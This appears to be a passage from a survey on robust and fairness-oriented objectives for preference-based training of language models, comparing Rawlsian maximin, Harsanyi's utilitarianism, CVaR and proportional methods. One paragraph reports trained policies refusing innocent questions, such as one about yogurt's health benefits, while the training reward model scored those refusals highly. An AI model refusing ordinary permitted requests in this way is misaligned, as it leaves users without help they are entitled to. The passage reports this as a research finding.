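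During training, DRRO gives a bonus to sampled responses with a high learned reward and a low probability, whereas the pessimistic methods above subtract from the reward. The budget grows as the policy moves away from the initial model. DRRO uses that distance as a proxy for error in the reward model, so what counts as unfamiliar again depends partly on the initial model.

The researchers trained a language model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and graded it with a larger reward model. The table shows each method's highest grade during training, measured as an improvement over the initial model and averaged over five runs.

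| Method | Highest grade |
|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The ensembles and worst-case reward did worse than training with no special protection, which supports the criticism that they were too cautious. DRRO's advantage is less certain, partly because the researchers used the larger reward model to set the initial budget and tune other settings, though not to update the policy. A simpler version of DRRO, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, reached only 1.17. The grader is also a single reward model, so the test can't measure how well the policy serves people who disagree.

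DRRO wouldn't distinguish such people even in theory, because only the average of their reward functions affects its objective. Suppose the consoling reply is worth 1 to eight people and −1 to two. Its average is 0.6, so DRRO treats this population like one where the reply is worth 0.6 to everyone. The Wasserstein set doesn't change this, because it reduces to the set of average rewards within $\delta$ of the learned ones.

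The average reward across people can still favor a minority with a lot at stake. In the grant example, it is higher when the response includes the information that the cautious reward model left out. But DRRO learns its rewards from comparisons, which aren't always enough to determine the average, and 80% of students would vote against including the information. The budget $\delta$ would have to cover the difference between the average and the learned reward, and more votes from the same students would not reduce that difference.

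## Whom do robust objectives favor, and what could justify that?

A developer who trains a model to maximize the lowest of several reward functions may be unsure which function is correct, or may know that each one is correct for somebody. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao address the first case, since their confidence set contains rival estimates of a single true reward. MaxMin-RLHF addresses the second, taking its worst case over the actual rewards of different groups. Caution in the first case protects everyone against the developer's ignorance, but in the second it needs a moral defense because it gives some people more at the expense of others.

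### One formula for beliefs and for people

The standard defense of caution about beliefs comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People don't care which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B explains this. If the probability of black were below one half, the probability of red would be above one half, and betting on red from urn B would be better than any bet on urn A.

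Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider several and judge a bet by its lowest expected utility:

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

Here $f$ is the bet, $u$ is the utility of its outcome, and $C$ is the set of probability distributions that the person considers. Someone who thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls values either bet on it at $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for urn A.

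Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose by this rule exactly when their choices meet a short list of conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if someone is indifferent between two bets, they find a random mixture of the two at least as good. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the uncertainty. The theorem covers choosing by the lowest expected utility, but Gilboa and Schmeidler note that it doesn't cover minimax regret, so the regret objectives need a different defense.

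Fairness researchers use the same formula for groups. As *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) explains, Williamson and Menon proposed in 2019 to measure fairness by CVaR, the average loss over the worst-off share of the data. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives a version for predefined groups:

$$\mathcal{R}=\sup_{\rho}\;\sum_g\rho_g L_g\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\rho_g\le\frac{\eta_g}{\alpha}$$

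$L_g$ is the loss of group $g$, $\eta_g$ is its share of the population, and $\rho_g$ is the weight that the adversary gives it. The result is the average loss when $\alpha=1$ and the highest group loss when $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share.

Ordinary training gives a loss of 0.22 for the eight people who want consolation and 1.61 for the two who want a plan. The formula then yields 0.50 at $\alpha=1$, 0.78 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.61 at $\alpha=0.2$. It yields the same three results if all ten people want the same thing and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that it is consolation and a 20% chance that it is a plan.

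More labels would show what everyone wants but would not remove a disagreement. A developer who knows that people split eight to two has the information that a person facing urn B lacks, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument does not justify favoring the two.

Their argument does apply when the developer doesn't know the split, but even then it may not help the minority. Suppose the share of users who want a plan could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. A model that always consoles never gives these users a plan, but it satisfies at least 70% of all users, and no other mix of the two replies has a better worst case.

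*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for comparing options, a difference that looking only at the minimum can obscure. One option is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively better if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's lowest. When the set contains people instead of beliefs, choosing an objectively better option leaves no group worse off, so it needs little defense. Neither the consoling reply nor the practical one is objectively better than the other, so choosing between them requires a different justification.

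### Rawls's argument and Harsanyi's objection

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers a reason to put the worst-off first. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic institutions of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position, talents or interests. Because each chooser could turn out to be anyone, the worst case across people is also the worst case for the chooser. Rawls holds that they would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, and would therefore judge institutions by how the least advantaged fare. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes this argument and then attacks it.

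Gray's lecture slides *Harsanyi and Rawls* attribute to Rawls three reasons for using the maximin rule. A rational person is averse to risk when a decision is so important, need not care only about having as much wealth or power as possible, and can apply the rule with modest information about utility. The last reason is weaker for preference learning, because MaxMin-RLHF must compare reward levels that have no common zero.

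Harsanyi also puts the chooser behind a veil, but his chooser has an equal chance of being each member of society and maximizes expected utility, which means choosing whatever gives people the highest average utility. Suppose one model must treat all ten people alike, and each person gets a utility of 1 from their preferred reply and 0 from the other. Harsanyi's chooser would pick a model that always consoles, for an average of 0.8, while a maximin chooser would pick one that gives each reply half the time, so that everyone gets 0.5.

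His main objection is that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little that person gains and however much others lose. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Under maximin, the doctor treats the cancer patient, who is worse off. The objection is just as serious for language models. If one model is worth 0.30 to the worst-off 1% of users and 0.31 to everyone else, and another is worth 0.29 and 0.95, maximin picks the first.

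Harsanyi adds that a person who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position. A person who applied the same rule to everyday choices would never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

Rawls replied in 1974, in a passage that Harsanyi quotes, that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi answers that the examples work equally well at a larger scale, since a country must also decide which of several hundred thousand patients get scarce care. He asks how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply. Scale is no obstacle to applying maximin to language models, because a single model may serve millions of people. But Rawls was writing about basic institutions. A chatbot is not obviously one, nor is the speech recognition service of Hashimoto and colleagues, who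 cite him, so anyone who borrows his argument has to show why it extends to such systems.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, gives a different defense, arguing that Rawls did not make a mistake in decision theory. He argues that Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal chances to model an ideal of impersonality in which individual utilities are added together. This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls exaggerates the chance of ending up in the worst position, because Rawls's chooser assigns no chances. It is a weaker answer to the antibiotic example, which is about whether the result is acceptable, regardless of how it was derived.

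### How much the others give up

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the trade into a short lemma. They consider two policies and divide users' possible preferences into an easy region and a hard one with probability $\varepsilon$. The robust policy is worth $u$ in the easy region and $v\le u$ in the hard one. The other policy is worth $u+\Delta$ and $v-\Delta$. The robust policy's worst case is better by $\Delta$, but its average is lower by

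$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta-\varepsilon\Delta=(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$$

The table takes $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\Delta=1$, with $u=5$ and $v=3$ as an illustration.

| Policy | Easy 90% | Hard 10% | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Robust | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |

The robust policy gives up 0.8 on average to gain 1 in the worst case. If the regions are groups of people, nine people each lose 1 so that a tenth person gains 1. If the hard region is only 1%, the average loss rises to 0.98 for the same worst-case gain.

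In the lemma, the gain and the loss per person are equal, but maximin would allow a much worse exchange, and CVaR falls in between. The next table shows how much each member of a worst-off 10% must gain to offset a loss of 1 for everybody else under the objective, assuming that the group stays worst off.

| $\alpha$ | Weight on the worst-off 10% | Gain required per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 10% | 9 |
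| 0.5 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 or less (maximin) | 100% | any gain |

Harsanyi's objection that the worst-off get absolute priority applies only to the bottom row. A developer who thinks the worst-off should count for more, but not without limit, can choose a larger $\alpha$. Ramesh and colleagues' mixture of average and worst-group loss has a similar effect. Rawls's argument supports the bottom row but not these compromises, and it gives no basis for choosing between an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and one of 0.5.

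The lemma assumes that the two policies exist, so it doesn't show how often training forces such a choice. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, is designed to avoid the conflict. A preference here is a set of weights on objectives, which the user states in the prompt, for instance by asking for a reply that is 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary shifts the weights toward those for which the model currently performs worst. Lee and colleagues prove that if one model can come close to the best attainable result for every set of weights, so that no user has to give up much, it also comes close to the best worst case.

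The reward models' scores are the adversary's only measure of who is badly served. When the weights strongly favored harmlessness, policies trained on one of the datasets refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, so users who received them would have looked well served, but a different reward model gave the same refusals low scores.

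### Leveling down

One way to make groups equal is to make the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down and argues that many fairness measures encourage it. According to the paper, developers who look only at how performance is distributed between groups practice "strict egalitarianism by default", although they aimed to improve outcomes for disadvantaged people.

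Whether this criticism applies to a robust objective depends on the objective's formula. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) describes absolute and squared differences between groups as widely used measures. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) proposes, as one option, the average of the groups' risks plus a penalty for risks above that average. The table applies the absolute difference, the highest loss and this penalized average to three models and two groups of equal size, with a penalty weight of 1.

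| Losses of the two groups | Difference | Highest loss | Average plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An objective that minimizes the difference between the groups scores the bottom model as highly as the middle one and higher than the top one, even though both groups would be better off with the top model. A worst-group objective would not select the bottom model. Defenders of maximin can therefore reply that it never harms one group unless another, worse-off group gains.

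The reply is incomplete, because the worst-group objective scores the top and middle models equally and so does not prevent the harm. For the same reason, a group that splits 95 to 5 lost almost all of its representation while a group that splits 60 to 40 determined the loss. Rawls's remedy, which Harsanyi mentions in a footnote, is to compare arrangements that are equally good for the worst-off by how good they are for the second-worst-off, and so on. This rule picks the top model, and the penalized average does too without any extra step.

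### Who draws the groups

Which users a worst-group objective favors also depends on the categories the developer uses. Suppose 100 users live in two regions. In the north, 50 users have a loss of 0.2 and 10 have a loss of 1.4. In the south, 30 users have a loss of 0.3 and 10 have a loss of 1.1. The average loss is 0.4 in the north and 0.5 in the south, so training favors the south. If the developer records the ten dissatisfied southerners as a separate group, training favors them instead. If the developer also separates the ten dissatisfied northerners, training favors those northerners.

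Splitting a group can raise the highest group loss but never lower it. People whom the model serves badly therefore gain when the developer gives them their own category, while people in groups nobody thought to record get no special protection.

A developer can avoid defining groups by applying the risk measure to individuals, as *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) suggests when individuals' sensitive characteristics are unknown. With $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR would prioritize the ten northerners, but it would give ten careless labelers the same priority.

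*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) argues that researchers must defend their choice of affected people, and their scale for measuring what those people have at stake, rather than accept whatever a convenient dataset provides. If researchers assign someone no stake, that person has no effect on the calculation. By this standard, testing a method on five countries in a survey collection can show that it works on those countries' data, but not that countries are the right groups to protect.

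### Proportional shares

Several recent methods replace the worst case with a different idea of fair treatment. The table compares them for the eight and the two, in percent. The first three rules use one policy for everyone.

| Rule | The eight get their preferred reply | The two get theirs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Proportional shares | 80 | 20 | 68 |
| Worst group | 50 | 50 | 50 |
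| A policy for each known group | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Giving groups influence in proportion to their size lets a small group affect the outcome without deciding it. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to match the probability of each reply to the share of people who like it best, using only anonymous pairwise comparisons. People who like a reply best choose it in every pairing, so their share of the population can't exceed the lowest percentage of choices it gets against any alternative. The method computes this upper limit for each reply and makes the reply's probability proportional to it.

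Suppose a third reply mixes consolation with practical advice. Five people rank the replies consoling, mixed, practical. Three rank them practical, mixed, consoling, and two rank them mixed, practical, consoling.

| Reply | Favorite of | Lowest share in any pairing | Probability under the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Mixed | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| Practical | 30% | 30% | 23% |

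The method favors people whose first choice is a common second choice among others. The two who like the mixed reply best get almost twice their share, while the others get 77% of theirs. Some error is unavoidable, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. With $M$ possible replies, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share.

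Kim, Zhang and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by lying. A group with share $w$ can never raise the probability of its favorite above $(1+w)/2$. For a group of 8% that limit is 54%, which is weak, though the paper proves tighter limits for particular cases. If the five who want consolation falsely rank the practical reply second, the probability of the consoling reply rises from 38% to 42%. The probability of the practical reply, which they like least, also rises to 42%. The bound applies only to how often a group gets its favorite, so it differs from strategyproofness, which concerns whether an individual benefits from lying.

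Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If one reply beats every other in pairwise votes, a majoritarian method always gives that reply, while a proportional one can also give others. The researchers therefore add a parameter that gradually shifts the method from one to the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In the most proportional setting, recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, and every group got at least 49% of its share. In the most majoritarian setting, which matched RLHF, the win rate was 78%, but at least one group got nothing.

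The drop in performance was smaller in a test with a language model and two kinds of simulated groups. Where the groups differed in preferred style, the proportional method won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model, and DPO won 84.8%. The guaranteed fraction of each group's share rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50 with the proportional method. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the replies, so these figures may be noisy.

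Proportional shares are easier to defend when replies are public statements and people want their views to appear among them than when each reply goes to one person. In the second case, a stressed worker who wants a plan gets one only 20% of the time, and gains nothing when someone who wanted consolation gets a plan instead.

### Comparing each group with its own best result

Matching replies to the user is more useful for private advice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume the model can see which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap, so a user can be both a nurse and a night worker. Training a separate model for every combination would divide the data too finely, since $K$ groups can have up to $2^K$ combinations. The researchers instead use one comparison per user to learn a single policy whose replies depend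 on group membership.

They judge the policy in each group by its distortion, the welfare of the best fixed mix of replies for that group divided by the welfare that the policy achieves. Their guarantee holds for all groups at once. As data accumulate, each group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

$\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the reply that is better for them. The limit is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and about 5 at $\beta=10$. It gets worse as $\beta$ rises because consistent choices show which reply someone prefers but not how strongly.

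Like regret, distortion compares a group's result with the best that group could get, so no group gains priority just because its members are hard to please. The guarantee is strongest for groups whose members agree. If almost everyone in a group has the same favorite reply, and the policy is free to give it, the distortion approaches 1. If a group is divided, the guarantee covers its average, and some members may do badly. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise votes.

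The method's results are still less reliable for groups with few members in the data, as they are with MaxMin-RLHF and the regret objective. The developer must also name the groups before training, though allowing them to overlap makes that choice less restrictive.

### Asking some people more often

Developers also favor people when they decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses a language model to predict the rest. The prediction is worse for some people than for others. The researchers define a person's supervision utility $U_i$ as one minus the average squared error of their labels, and choose questions to maximize

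$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\epsilon)^\rho}{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ lets the developer give priority to a chosen group, such as students on an educational service. The exponent $\rho$ sets how much priority goes to people whom the model predicts badly. At $\rho=1$ the rule uses only the weighted average, and as $\rho$ becomes very negative it approaches maximin.

With the researchers' settings of $\rho=-5$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, a given improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for a person with a utility of 0.7 as for one with 0.9. They also gave a target group double weight, so an improvement for a poorly predicted person outside that group (utility 0.7) would count slightly more than the same improvement for a well-predicted person inside it (utility 0.9).

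In tests with simulated people, true labels for 20% of the comparisons produced 75% to 86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that true labels for all of them would have produced. Favoring someone in this way somewhat reduces accuracy for other people but doesn't directly give them a reply they dislike. This kind of priority is the easiest to defend because it addresses a lack of knowledge about people without deciding how to settle their disagreements.

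The formula can still favor the wrong people. If the models correctly predict that someone will choose at random, their expected squared error on each question to that person is 0.25. For someone who picks one reply 90% of the time, it is 0.09. The method counts any human label as error-free, so it would spend more of its budget on the person who chooses at random, whose answers are less informative.

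### What role do the labelers play?

Whether training wrongs people by ignoring their labels depends on why the developer asked for the labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they may hold authority, so that their choices give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not those choices are right.

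The table extends this argument to robust objectives.

| Role | What a dissenting label means | Objective that fits | A mismatch that wrongs someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A failure to apply their standard | Noise correction, trimming | The company presents its own choices as the public's |
| Evidence about a fact | A mistake, or knowledge that others lack | Worst case over beliefs | Worst-group training gives users a false answer to satisfy a mistaken group |
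| Evidence about preferences | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Worst case over sampling error or shifts in population | Noise correction removes a minority from the account of its community |
| Authority | A vote | Proportional shares, or a priority that voters could accept | Trimming takes away the vote |

Coyne's example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They chose labelers using 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff. Discarding a dissenting label does not wrong the labeler, whose job was to apply someone else's standard. But it would be wrong for the company to then suggest that independent people decided. Coyne warns that responsibility for harm may then seem to pass to the labelers while the company keeps control.

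For factual questions, such as whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne recommends labelers with relevant knowledge. These questions have one right answer, so it makes sense to use a confidence set rather than a compromise between groups. But this doesn't justify deleting unusual labels. Coyne notes that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. Night workers, for example, may be the only ones to notice that standard sleep advice would be bad for them. A method that trims their labels as outliers discards that evidence and treats them as unreliable about their own lives.

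When the question is what a community finds offensive, the correct answer is the share of people who hold each view. If 80% of people accept a phrase and 20% object, a model trained with a debiased loss that assumes a 20% flip rate will predict that nobody objects. Worst-group training errs in the other direction and leads the model to predict an even split. Both predictions misdescribe the community, even if someone could defend one of them as a rule for deciding what the model should do.

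Coyne places GR-DPO under authority because Ramesh and colleagues defend it as ensuring that no group is disproportionately disadvantaged. This classification fits their stated aim better than their data. On Coyne's account, labelers have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to accept their decisions, whereas Ramesh and colleagues treated each country's most popular survey answer as the view of the whole country.

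Authority doesn't directly justify maximin either. Coyne takes majority rule as the usual starting point, particularly where people vote on many questions and those who lose one vote can win another. If the voters have agreed to majority rule, a developer who applies a worst-group objective overrides their decision, and the majority can fairly complain. The case for majority rule is weaker when the same two people in ten lose every time. A proportional rule gives this minority something and a worst-group rule gives it more, but the voters or their representatives would need a say in which to use.

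No single role suits every question in a typical preference dataset. Coyne recommends settling style mainly by the designers' judgment, offensiveness by community standards, facts by knowledgeable labelers and political controversies by a representative body. The choice between consoling a stressed worker and suggesting a plan looks at first like a matter of style. If it is, the company may decide, and the two dissenters have not been denied a vote. They may still object as users that the model doesn't help them.

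Whether labels are treated as evidence about preferences or as votes also affects when predictions can replace people's answers. In Ding and colleagues' main setting, a language model supplies 80% of the labels. An accurate prediction is nearly as good as an answer if labels are evidence, but if they are votes, a person whose vote is predicted correctly still hasn't voted.
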